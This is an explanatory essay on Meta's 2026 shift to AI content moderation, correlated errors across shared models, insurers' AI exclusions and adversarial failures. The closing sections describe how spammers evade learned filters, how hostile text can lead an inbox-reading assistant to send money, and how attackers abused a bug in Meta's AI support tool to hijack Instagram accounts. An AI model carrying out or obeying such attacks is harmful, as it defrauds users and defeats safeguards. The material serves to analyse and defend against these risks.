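In March 2026, Meta said it would deploy more advanced AI once the systems consistently did better than its current methods, and would rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). These had included reviewers from Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In early tests, the systems found twice as much content soliciting adults for sex as review teams did, and made over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. They also worked in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, whereas Meta had previously covered about 80 languages.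 People would continue to play "a key role" in the riskiest decisions, and Meta's first example was appeals against disabled accounts.

Automation also spares reviewers some of the work that harms them. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the journalist Charles Arthur's point that people object both when moderators are traumatised by what they have to watch and when AI takes their jobs.

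By June, Meta had replaced human reviewers with language models for about half of review requests, and it aimed for 90 per cent or more in some categories by the end of the year, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). The newspaper's sources expected the change to save billions of dollars a year, but Meta disputed that cost was the reason and cited better quality, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. ifeng Tech (2026), a Chinese news site summarising the same report, adds that human reviewers usually handled users' appeals.

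*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that months after the March announcement, Meta also laid off thousands of people, including some who judged accounts and handled appeals. In November, employees told the *Guardian* that layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds. Several times, one employee had gone to raise a problem with a particular team and found the whole team gone, according to *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

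### Disputed bans and election-season errors

In July the *New York Times* reported on people who said Meta had banned them by mistake. Camille Hanson and her husband teach English from Portugal through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not "request another review of this decision". The Digital Services Act entitles users in Portugal to take such a dispute to an outside body, but that body would need Meta to send it the content.

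After hackers seized her accounts, Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent Meta her identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

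Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the *Times* asked about. If so, the five cases are not evidence that the new models wrongly ban people. But the reply does not address the complaint about appeals. Whichever tool closed Rodney's accounts, she needed someone at Meta who could look at her documents and act on them.

More errors came during the autumn elections. At about 1:30 p.m. on 17 October, during a national day of action to encourage early voting, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition. The account was back after about 90 minutes, but its administrators could not use it for several hours, so the disruption lasted through the busiest part of the coalition's day. Meta first blamed unusually heavy activity. The next day it said its security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles and posts.

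During Brazil's presidential election, which President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won in a runoff on 25 October, his campaign accused Meta of restricting his accounts and favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Its examples included an automatic translation that turned "Flávio, future prisoner" into "Flávio future president". Meta blamed technical errors. Brazil's electoral court ordered the company to treat the candidates equally or be fined 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Prosecutors argued that the errors had varied by candidate, which made Meta's explanation less convincing. Bolsonaro's campaign later said that Meta had treated it unfairly too.

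The measures Meta listed for the court included human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. So Meta can arrange fast human correction for a few important accounts. Two hours is a reasonable limit during a campaign, when a correction after 65 days would be useless. These cases are weak evidence about language models, because Meta traced them to security systems and technical faults rather than to a model misreading a post.

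### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes

The employees who spoke to the *Guardian* in November said that the AI handled nuance poorly, especially outside English, and often removed posts it should have left up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes one who found it "so much more difficult now" to reach anyone able to help with a complicated case. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made on average 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 per cent more actual violations.

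On the same set of posts, that would be a clear improvement. For example, if reviewers make 100 removals and 90 are correct, the AI would make 99 correct removals and about 9 wrong ones, assuming "mistakes" means wrong removals. Precision would rise from 90 to 92 per cent.

But the AI may not be judging the same number of posts. One employee's worry was that faster systems can make mistakes on a greater scale. If Meta's figure means 13 per cent fewer mistakes per decision, the total is the same as before when decisions have grown by a factor of 1 / 0.87, or about 1.15. Any growth beyond 15 per cent produces more mistakes than people used to make. Suppose reviewers made 100 million decisions and got 5 per cent wrong:

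| Who decides | Decisions | Error rate | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 million | 5% | 5.0 million |
| AI | 100 million | 4.35% | 4.35 million |
| AI | 115 million | 4.35% | 5.0 million |
| AI | 150 million | 4.35% | 6.5 million |
| AI | 200 million | 4.35% | 8.7 million |

Making more moderation decisions can still be worthwhile. Meta says its early tests stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. If most of the extra decisions are like these, users may gladly accept some additional wrong removals. The appeals department would still have to handle the additional errors, and at Meta it would do so after layoffs.

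Meta has not published how many more decisions its systems now make. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, more than six times the 2025 rate. The group can count only the cases it hears about, though, and a takedown is not necessarily a mistake.

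Meta and its employees could both be right about accuracy, because the average can improve while results get worse for some users. Suppose human moderators make 1,000 mistakes, 900 in widely spoken languages and 100 in smaller ones. If the AI makes 20 per cent fewer mistakes in the first group and 50 per cent more in the second, its total is 720 plus 150, or 870, which is 13 per cent fewer overall. Meta's figure would be correct, and speakers of the smaller languages would still have good reason to complain. Publishing error rates by language would show whether this is happening.

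### When similar systems decide and hear the appeal

An AI system that reviews appeals against a similar system's decisions is likely to repeat many of the original errors, as is a model that checks its own work.

Suppose 10,000 people appeal and 3,000 of them are right. A reviewer who judges the posts afresh and misses one in ten good appeals restores 2,700 posts. A system that repeats eight in ten of the original errors restores 600. If neither restores any posts that broke the rules, the reversal rate is 27 per cent with the reviewer and 6 per cent with the system. A manager who saw the rate fall from 27 to 6 per cent might conclude that the original decisions had become more accurate, when their accuracy hadn't changed and 2,100 more people had wrongly lost their appeals.

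The platform also loses examples it could have used for retraining, because it records a removal as correct when the post's owner wrongly loses an appeal. The problem could also affect Meta's published statistics, since the company has begun using AI to help measure how common violating content is. If the model that labels the sample is similar to the one that moderates posts, the estimate will leave out violating content that both miss.

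A second decision maker can also do better by having more information. A satirist can explain the joke, and a user can report that a hacker took over the account. If hackers had posted illegal images from Rodney's account, a model shown only the images would have been right to confirm that they broke the rules. But holding Rodney responsible would have been a mistake, and discovering that would have required her documents and the account's login history. AI could consider such evidence too. Meta has moved some account support to an AI assistant, although hackers had used its customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts in May.

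The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions independently, took its first case about an account ban in 2026. The case, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), concerned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed that Meta was right to ban the account permanently, but criticised how it had reached that decision. Meta had not reviewed the threats promptly. It acted only after the journalist complained to people she knew at the company, and someone without such contacts would have had no recourse.

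The Board also faulted Meta's penalties. Short of permanently banning an Instagram account for breaking its rules, Meta stops it from broadcasting live, which many users never do. It does not temporarily suspend accounts. The Board suggested temporarily blocking users from posting, which would make a wrong decision much easier to undo. Meta's published rules also conflicted, with a 30-day restriction on creating content after five strikes on one page and after ten on another.

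More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Many came from people who said Meta had banned them over child exploitation material they had never posted, or who could not find a way to appeal. Some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments, which suggests that no person had read them. People who feel wronged are the most likely to write in, so the comments cannot show how common such bans are.

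The Board considered an appeal against a ban "not effective" if it repeats the same automated process with the same inputs. It did not object to AI in appeals as such, but it wanted users to be able to give written reasons and platforms to prioritise human review for borderline cases, above all where a single violation leads to a permanent ban.

Even a small error rate in account bans would affect many people. Michael McConnell, a member of the Board, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many for entirely legitimate reasons. If it disabled one billion and got one in a thousand wrong, a million accounts would be disabled by mistake.

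Meta welcomed the decision, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued principles rather than the formal recommendations that Meta responds to publicly. The Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases, but it does not yet have a mandate to hear appeals from users Meta has banned.

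## Correlated failures, when many errors share one cause

Correlated failures are errors that tend to occur together because they share a cause, such as one model or one update. A platform that wrongly bans 100 people every day can plan its appeals staff around that number. If it instead wrongly bans nobody for 299 days and then 30,000 people on the next, the daily average is the same, but some of those people will wait months for an answer.

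### How many errors arrive in a day

Suppose a system makes n decisions a day and gets each one wrong with probability p. Count a wrong decision as 1 and a right one as 0, so that the day's errors are a sum of n ones and zeros. The average total is np. The variance measures how widely the total varies around that average, and it has two parts. Every decision adds p(1 − p), whether or not the errors are related. Every pairing of one decision with another adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p), where ρ is now the correlation between any two errors (Christiano used the same letter for the largest loss). Each of the n decisions pairs with n − 1 others, so

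variance = np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)ρp(1 − p) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation is the square root of this, which turns it back into a number of errors.

A system that makes 10,000 decisions a day with an error rate of 1 per cent averages 100 errors a day, whether or not the errors are correlated. If they are independent, the variance is 99 and the standard deviation is about 10. If the correlation between errors on any two decisions (ρ) is 0.01, the variance is about 101 times as large and the standard deviation rises to about 100.

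Even a correlation of 0.01 matters across 10,000 decisions. When one decision is wrong, the chance that any other is wrong rises from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, and this increase applies to all 9,999 others.

Now give the office a team that can correct 130 errors a day. The variance doesn't settle how often the team will fall behind, because errors can bunch in different ways. The last two rows of this table have the same average and the same ρ of 0.01:

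| How errors occur | Errors in a day | Days with more than 130 | Effect on the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 84 to 116 on nine days in ten | One or two in 1,000 | Almost always finishes |
| The error rate varies from day to day, and very bad days are rare | 5 to 300 on nine days in ten | About 27 in 100 | Starts more than half its days with a backlog, which averages about 136 errors over all days |
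| One bad update every 100 days | About 90, then 1,090 on the bad day | One in 100 | Has 960 errors left over and needs 24 days to clear them |

More permanent staff would help with the varying error rate. In the last case, they would be idle most of the time, and the office would do better with a quick way to undo the update and people it can call in.

A pilot project can easily miss a correlation that matters later. If ρ is only 0.0001, correlation raises the variance of the error count by 2 per cent in a pilot of 200 decisions, which nobody would notice among two or so errors. At 10,000 decisions a day, the same correlation doubles the variance of the daily error count.

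### When two checks miss the same error

Let p now be the chance that a check misses an error, and φ (phi) the correlation between the misses of two such checks. The chance that both miss is the product of the two probabilities plus the covariance:

p² + φp(1 − p)

If two checks each miss 5 per cent of errors and the misses are independent, 0.25 per cent of errors get past both. If the correlation between the misses (φ) is 0.6, about 3.1 per cent do, or about 12 times as many. Out of 10,000 errors, the first check lets 500 through. An independent second check catches 475 of those, and a correlated one catches only 190.

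An institution with two correlated checks can try to make them more accurate or less alike:

| Arrangement | Errors that pass both checks, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Each misses 5%, φ = 0.6 | 310 |
| Each misses 2.5%, φ = 0.6 | 153 |
| Each misses 5%, φ = 0.2 | 120 |
| One misses 5%, the other 15%, unrelated | 75 |
| Each misses 5%, unrelated | 25 |

A second reader who misses three times as many errors as the first, but whose misses are unrelated to the first reader's, is much more useful here than one who is as good as the first and thinks the same way. Meta's automated appeals are prone to shared errors if the system that reviews an appeal resembles the one that made the decision. When two checks miss equally often, φ, the correlation between their errors, equals the error consistency κ, so an office can estimate it by running both checks on the same cases.

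### How closely models' errors match

Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they choose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. This figure is not a φ of 0.6, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. Calculating φ requires knowing how often both models fail on the same question.

Besides the 71 models behind that figure, Kim and colleagues looked at 349 models on another leaderboard. These had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random guesses.

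They then asked what made a pair of models alike. Among the 349 models, coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing a basic architecture added about 8. Among the 71, coming from the same company added only 2 points, while agreement rose by more than 5 points if either model was one standard deviation more accurate than average. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two, so asking each supplier where its model came from would not have warned a buyer.

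Shared errors also distort measurement. When one model graded the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

Models also make correlated errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it barely changed when Spiro left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the variance formula, averaging three forecasts with that correlation reduces the variance of the error by only 15 per cent, compared with 67 per cent if their errors were independent.

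Some of that correlation is bad luck rather than shared bias. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an event nobody could have foreseen counts as a large error for every model. For comparison, Spiro cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those people answered different questions from the models. The three models are also old.

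Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors were spreading to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but their movement towards the truth explained this shift. The study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, so it is weak evidence that people still forecast independently of the models. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled and beat all three models by a wide margin. People with less practice may rely on a model more.

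### One system for many decision-makers

In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed what happens when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. They called this "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farms that plant a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes the 2021 model, in which two firms take turns to hire one person each. Each firm can use its own algorithm or a somewhat more accurate one that is open to both. In some cases, each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two people they hire would be better on average if both firms used their own. This is because a second firm using the shared algorithm takes the runner-up from a list whose mistakes the first firm has already acted on, instead of bringing new information from its own algorithm.

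When many institutions make the same mistake about a person, that person may have nowhere else to go. Hedden and Raghavan recount the case of Kyle Behm, from a 2016 book by Cathy O'Neil. Firm after firm rejected Behm, who eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected a mental health condition.

Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses one good borrower in ten. If five lenders use unrelated models with this error rate, all five will refuse one good borrower in 100,000. If they share a model, all five will refuse one in ten.

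Real models make partly correlated decisions, as Kim and colleagues found when they simulated hiring with 20 language models and 60 real CVs. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms chose independently at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. If they all used one model, 75 per cent would get none. With the firms using a mixture of models, about 20 per cent got none, roughly the share expected if five or six firms chose independently. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been poor candidates whom every firm was right to reject.

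### What the critics of monoculture get right

Raghavan has since come to doubt much of the case against monoculture. He and the philosopher Brian Hedden examined three groups of objections and rejected the best-known one, that a shared algorithm excludes more people.

Their main reply is that the number of jobs doesn't depend on the algorithm. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. An applicant rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, since the runner-up at the first firm may rank first at the next once the top applicant has taken a job. On this view, my example of five lenders is misleading because it assumes they have enough money to approve almost every good borrower. A second simulation by Kim and colleagues, with a fixed number of jobs, is consistent with this reply. Applicants who found work got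 jobs they ranked higher when all the firms used one model, because the same people received most of the offers and could choose among them.

Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that monoculture is more likely to shut out a whole social group. If every available algorithm is extremely biased against one group or another, a single shared algorithm is certain to exclude some group, while a mixture may not. If none is that biased, a single algorithm will not exclude any group entirely, but a mixture still could by accident. They see no reason to think one situation is more realistic than the other.

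The reply is much weaker where there is no fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan concede this with the example of film awards, where every jury could give its prize to the same actor. A benefits office that wrongly refuses one claimant does not pay another as a result, and a hospital that misses one patient's heart attack does not catch someone else's. Most of the errors that institutions handle are of this kind. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to later work.

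Other objections concern what people can do to improve their chances. Some critics worry that a single algorithm leaves applicants too little room to do better next time, and others worry that it gives them one target to manipulate. Hedden and Raghavan think these considerations count both for and against using a single algorithm. For instance, a mixture of algorithms rewards people who send out many applications, who tend to have more time and money.

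They find objections about information more convincing, because many independent judges together know more than any one of them does. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that each used their own algorithm hired better people than firms that shared a single algorithm of the same quality. A single algorithm that averaged all the separate ones did slightly better than both, but building one may be impractical because someone would have to collect everything the separate firms know.

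Perhaps the most compelling objection, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that a shared system may stop testing uncertain options too soon. If the first few recruiters scroll past a good candidate's profile, a hiring platform may stop showing it and so never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. Separate systems would each have to make that mistake for the candidate to be overlooked everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan prove, for a simple case with two options of unknown quality, that over a long enough period a monoculture is more likely to fail to identify the better one. Platforms can reduce the problem by deliberately trying uncertain options, and many already do.

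Correlated failures make errors harder to absorb because some errors become visible only when another institution decides differently. If one bank refuses a good borrower and another lends to the same person and is repaid, the repayment leaves a record that somebody could learn from. If all the banks use the same model and it rejects the borrower, nobody makes the loan and there is no such record.

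Human decisions are correlated too. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. An institution should therefore compare the correlation among an AI's errors with the correlation among its staff's errors, which may be well above zero.

### Finding a shared error once

One practical advantage of a shared error is that once somebody finds it, the supplier can fix it for everyone. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination may be easier to detect when all the outcomes come from one algorithm than when they come from dozens of interacting ones. In the Exchange Online incident, Microsoft could correct its link rule for all its customers, though it took a week to finish releasing their mail.

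When agencies share a software fault, how quickly it is found can depend on who sees the complaints. If 20 agencies each wrongly refuse 50 people a day because of different faults, and each takes 100 days to find its own, they make 100,000 errors in total. If they all have the same fault and send their complaints to the supplier, the supplier has 20 times as many cases to work from. If it then finds the fault in ten days, the total is 10,000 errors. But if each agency keeps its complaints to itself, the search may still take 100 days, and all 100,000 errors will fall on the same kind of person, who cannot point to another agency that decided correctly.

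A supplier that can repair every customer's system in an hour can also break them all that quickly with a faulty update, so it has good reason to try each update on a small share of cases first.

### Training models to fail differently

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, look for ways to reduce shared errors at the source. They ask whether a developer with only one set of training data can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. They compare this with the ideal of training each model on its own independent data. If each of those independent models wrongly rejects a given applicant with probability q, all k of them do so with probability q to the power k. With q at 10 per cent, three models would all wrongly reject the applicant one time in 1,000.

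The answer depends on why the models fail. Training usually involves some randomness, such as the order in which a model sees its examples. If an applicant's result depends mainly on that randomness, training again on the same data with a new random start can produce a model that gets the case right. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for a class of methods called replicable, which almost always produce the same model from different samples as long as the random start stays the same. Because the choice of sample makes little difference to these methods, much of their remaining error comes from the random start, which the developer can change. The chance that all the models fail then shrinks exponentially as their number grows.

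If the data itself is the problem, retraining models on it does not help. Suppose a group of qualified people makes up one in 1,000 applicants. A sample of 1,000 past applicants has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of them, in which case every model trained on it may reject the whole group. The chance falls to 5 per cent with 3,000 records and 0.7 per cent with 5,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, collecting more data is unavoidable.

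These theorems are about systems that give yes-or-no answers, and the researchers do not test them on language models. An institution can still use them by first training several models on the same data with different random starts. If all the models fail on the same cases, the institution probably needs new data rather than another model.

### Why insurers worry about shared failures

Insurance pays for errors that other safeguards miss, and it depends on independence more openly than any other correction process. Suppose each of an insurer's customers has a 1 per cent chance of making a $100,000 claim this year. The insurer expects to pay $1,000 per customer, and it needs a reserve in case claims are higher. The variance formula gives the standard deviation of its total claims as a share of what it expects to pay:

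| Customers | Independent claims | ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 140% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 99% |

When claims are independent, a larger pool makes the total more predictable, so the insurer can hold a smaller reserve for each customer. Even a slight correlation between claims removes most of that benefit. An insurer with a million customers is then hardly safer than one with 10,000, and it has 100 times as much to lose.

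Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle a single loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*. In November 2026 Aon gave a similar warning about failures at large technology providers (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*).

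Using several suppliers may not prevent AI systems from failing together. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes research by Zurich Insurance and the University of St. Gallen, based on 50 interviews, that distinguishes concentration from correlation. Concentration means that many companies depend on the same provider, so one outage affects them all. An insurer can discover it by asking customers which providers they use. Correlation means that separate systems fail alike because they have similar data or designs, and it may become apparent only when similar claims and complaints build up at unconnected companies. The report's example of a shared dependency is a non-AI case, the faulty security update that disabled about 8.5 million devices in 2024.

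### What insurers have excluded

In 2025 several American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, W.R. Berkley proposed to refuse any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A customer could then lose cover merely because someone suing it alleged that AI was involved. AIG told regulators that generative AI was a wide-ranging technology and that claims would probably increase, but that it had no current plans to use the exclusion.

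Standard wording followed in January 2026 from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms for much of the industry. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, sets out its three versions, which insurers can add to general liability policies:

- **CG 40 47** removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI.
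- **CG 40 48** removes only the personal and advertising injury cover, which includes claims such as defamation.
- **CG 35 08** removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from policies for products and completed work.

Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that by April, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had each filed to adopt these forms or their own equivalents. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. CSIS cites a report that regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests. These figures don't show how many customers have lost cover, and a lawyer who defends insurance cases told Jergler in July that nobody would know until policies came up for renewal.

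Correlated losses are only one reason insurers have added AI exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the exclusion forms, told Jergler that AI creates exposures nobody had considered when insurers set their premiums, and that without exclusions some insurers might refuse to cover a customer at all. CSIS emphasises that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or how carefully they use them, so insurers cannot charge careless customers more. Lawsuits are also increasing quickly. Insurers might have added exclusions for these reasons even if AI errors were independent, so the exclusions are weak evidence of how correlated those errors are.

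Some in the insurance industry think the AI exclusions go too far. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

### The cover that remains

Many older policies still cover AI by default, because they neither mention nor exclude it. Cyber insurers, including QBE, MSIG and Beazley, were mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI rather than excluding it, according to an August Reuters report cited by Cueto. A few insurers sell explicit cover. CFC added it to seven kinds of policy in June 2026, and Munich Re evaluated a mortgage-screening tool and insures its performance. But such products cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS.

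CSIS also reproduces an analysis of 14 AI risks across eight kinds of business insurance, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are marked as excluded. That count overstates the gap, because a company needs only one of its policies to cover each risk. A claim that an AI hiring tool discriminated, for example, still falls under employment practices insurance.

A company without cover may be unable to recover its losses from the AI developer either. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with an exception for intellectual property claims. A firm that pays $50,000 a year and loses $2 million because of a model's error could recover at most $50,000. If the firm cannot pay the people it harmed, they bear the loss.

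Governments have stepped in before when correlated losses were too large for private insurers. The United States did so for nuclear accidents in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002, and Britain for terrorism in 1993. CSIS proposes a similar federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, but points out that the nuclear scheme covers only about 100 reactors, at known sites and under one regulator. Thousands of companies use the leading AI models, and an insurer often cannot tell which of its customers do.

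## Adversarial failures, when someone provokes the error

An adversarial failure is an error that someone deliberately provokes and can often repeat. An AI system's error rate is a poor guide to such failures because it describes the cases that happen to come in. Similarly, insurers base fire premiums on how often buildings burn down by accident. That rate is a poor guide to whether the owner of a failing business will set a fire, and policies generally don't cover fires that owners set in their own property.

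### One flaw, 10,000 losses

Suppose an online shop uses software to approve refunds, and a flaw makes it wrongly pay out $100 on one request in a million. The shop gets a million requests a year, so it can expect to lose about $100 a year, too little for anyone to investigate. Then a customer works out what triggers the flaw and uses it 10,000 times before the shop fixes it. The shop loses $1 million, although its error rate on everyone else's requests is still one in a million.

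Testing on ordinary cases would probably have missed the flaw, because a test of 100,000 randomly chosen requests has less than a 10 per cent chance of including even one that triggers it.

Once someone is choosing the cases, the loss depends on how often they can repeat the error before the institution stops them:

loss = attempts per day × share that succeed × days until the fix × harm per success

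Here the customer made 1,000 attempts a day for ten days, and every one succeeded. The shop could have reduced its loss in several ways:

| What the shop does | Wrong refunds | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the flaw after ten days | 10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Fixes it after one day | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| Fixes it after ten days, but allows each customer only 20 refunds a day | 200 | $20,000 |
| Fixes it after ten days and recovers nine refunds in ten | 10,000 | $100,000 |

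The daily limit does the most here, but a customer who can open 50 accounts gets around it completely.

Limits also slow the search for flaws. Someone trying requests at random would need about a million attempts to find this one, which would take nearly three years at 1,000 a day and 137 years at 20 a day. Real attackers are quicker because they learn from each refusal, and once one of them shares a request that works, the others don't have to search.

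### Spammers and learned filters

Email services have faced this problem for decades. Filters that learn from examples did well at first, but spammers soon found ways to fool them (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, *Adversarial Classification*, 2004). Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes how each side responded to the other. Early spam had predictable subject lines, such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", which mail programs could easily block. When filters began scanning the text for telltale words, spammers broke up the words with stray punctuation and invisible code. Some filters then removed these additions before scanning the message and counted them as further evidence of spam.

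Spammers also padded their messages with ordinary words to make them look legitimate. Lowd and Meek tested this on two types of filter in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. Adding random or common words did not work against one of them, according to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). To do better, a spammer had to guess which words a particular filter treated as signs of legitimate mail, or find out by testing it.

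*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports that Lowd and Meek thought the only effective remedy was to retrain the filter periodically. The paper offers another remedy, a filter in which nothing can count in a message's favour, so padding has no effect. But such a filter must also ignore genuine evidence that a message is legitimate.

Dalvi and colleagues treated filtering as a game between the filter's designer and the spammer. The spammer looks for the cheapest changes that get a message through, and makes them only if they cost less than the delivered message would earn. Suppose a filter flags any message whose odds of being spam are above 9 to 1, and gives an advertisement odds of 180 to 1. If each change of wording halves the odds, the spammer needs five changes. If each change also makes the advertisement vaguer and loses $10 in sales, the disguise costs $50,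 so a mailing that would earn $40 is not worth disguising.

A filter can therefore be useful even if a determined spammer could fool it. In experiments, a filter designed to anticipate the spammer's best move did much better than a standard one. But the model assumes that the spammer knows exactly how the original filter works and that each side knows the other's costs, which is more than they usually know.

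### How defenders respond

Stein (2011), in a presentation on Facebook's defences, divided an attack into four phases: attack, detect, defence and mutate. The attacker controls the first two because the defenders have not noticed the attack or are still preparing a response. *The Adversarial Cycle of Computer Attacks and Defenses* explains that the defenders then block the attack and have the advantage until the attacker notices the block and finds a way around it. Defenders gain by responding quickly and by making their response hard to notice.

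Rapid updates fix the error sooner, and rate limits reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make. Sender reputation makes an attack harder to repeat. If an email service records how each sender has behaved, a spammer who uses an address for one large mailing ruins that address's reputation and has to build up a new one.

Keeping the rules secret makes flaws harder to find, but some information always gets out. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes spammers who refine their methods based on which messages get through.

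Secrecy also harms honest users. A filter that silently deletes mail reveals very little to a spammer, but when one deleted a court order sent to the law firm Odom & Barlow, the firm had no sign that it had missed anything.

### What language models change

Language models make attacks easier to copy. A spammer had to tailor the padding in a message to a particular filter, but people can attack a language model in plain language, and anyone can reuse wording that works. The same wording may also work on other products built on that model, and perhaps on rival models, which make some of the same errors.

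More importantly, a system that reads hostile text may now also be able to act on it. If a spam filter misjudges a fraudulent message, the message lands in an inbox and a person still has to fall for it. If an assistant reads that inbox and can make payments, it may send the money without a person being involved. *Wild Patterns*, a review of research on attacks against machine learning, warned in 2017 that the learned component can be the weakest link in a security system. Designers can put the most important limits outside the model, in ordinary software that blocks certain actions whatever the model decides. For example, the software could hold any large payment to a new recipient until a person approves it.

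Defenders can use AI too. Meta says one of its systems stopped an account takeover after noticing a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Each of these on its own would have looked harmless to a human reviewer.

### Meta's support chatbot

In March 2026 Meta began a wider rollout of an AI support assistant that could act for users, including by resetting passwords, and typically replied in under five seconds. Meta had reported in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30 per cent in the United States and Canada that year.

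High Touch Support, one of Meta's AI-assisted tools, let people who were locked out of Instagram ask for a password reset link by email. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, a bug in separate code kept the system from properly checking whether the email address belonged to the account. Attackers could therefore receive links for accounts they did not own.

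The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May, 44 days later. But Isaac and Tan's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026) dates the hackers' discovery of the bug to May. According to internal Meta documents cited in the article, the attack affected about 34,000 accounts. Hackers breached 20,000 of these and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The hackers also posted messages mocking President Trump from the Obama White House's old account, which had been dormant since 2017.

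Meta told Maine that 20,225 people were affected, but said in a letter to Nebraska that such counts are an upper bound, because the real owners may have made some of the logins. Resetting a password was not enough to get into an account with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. That separate check probably protected many of the other 14,000 or so accounts. If the takeovers were spread evenly over the 44 days, stopping them after one day would have limited the number to about 460.

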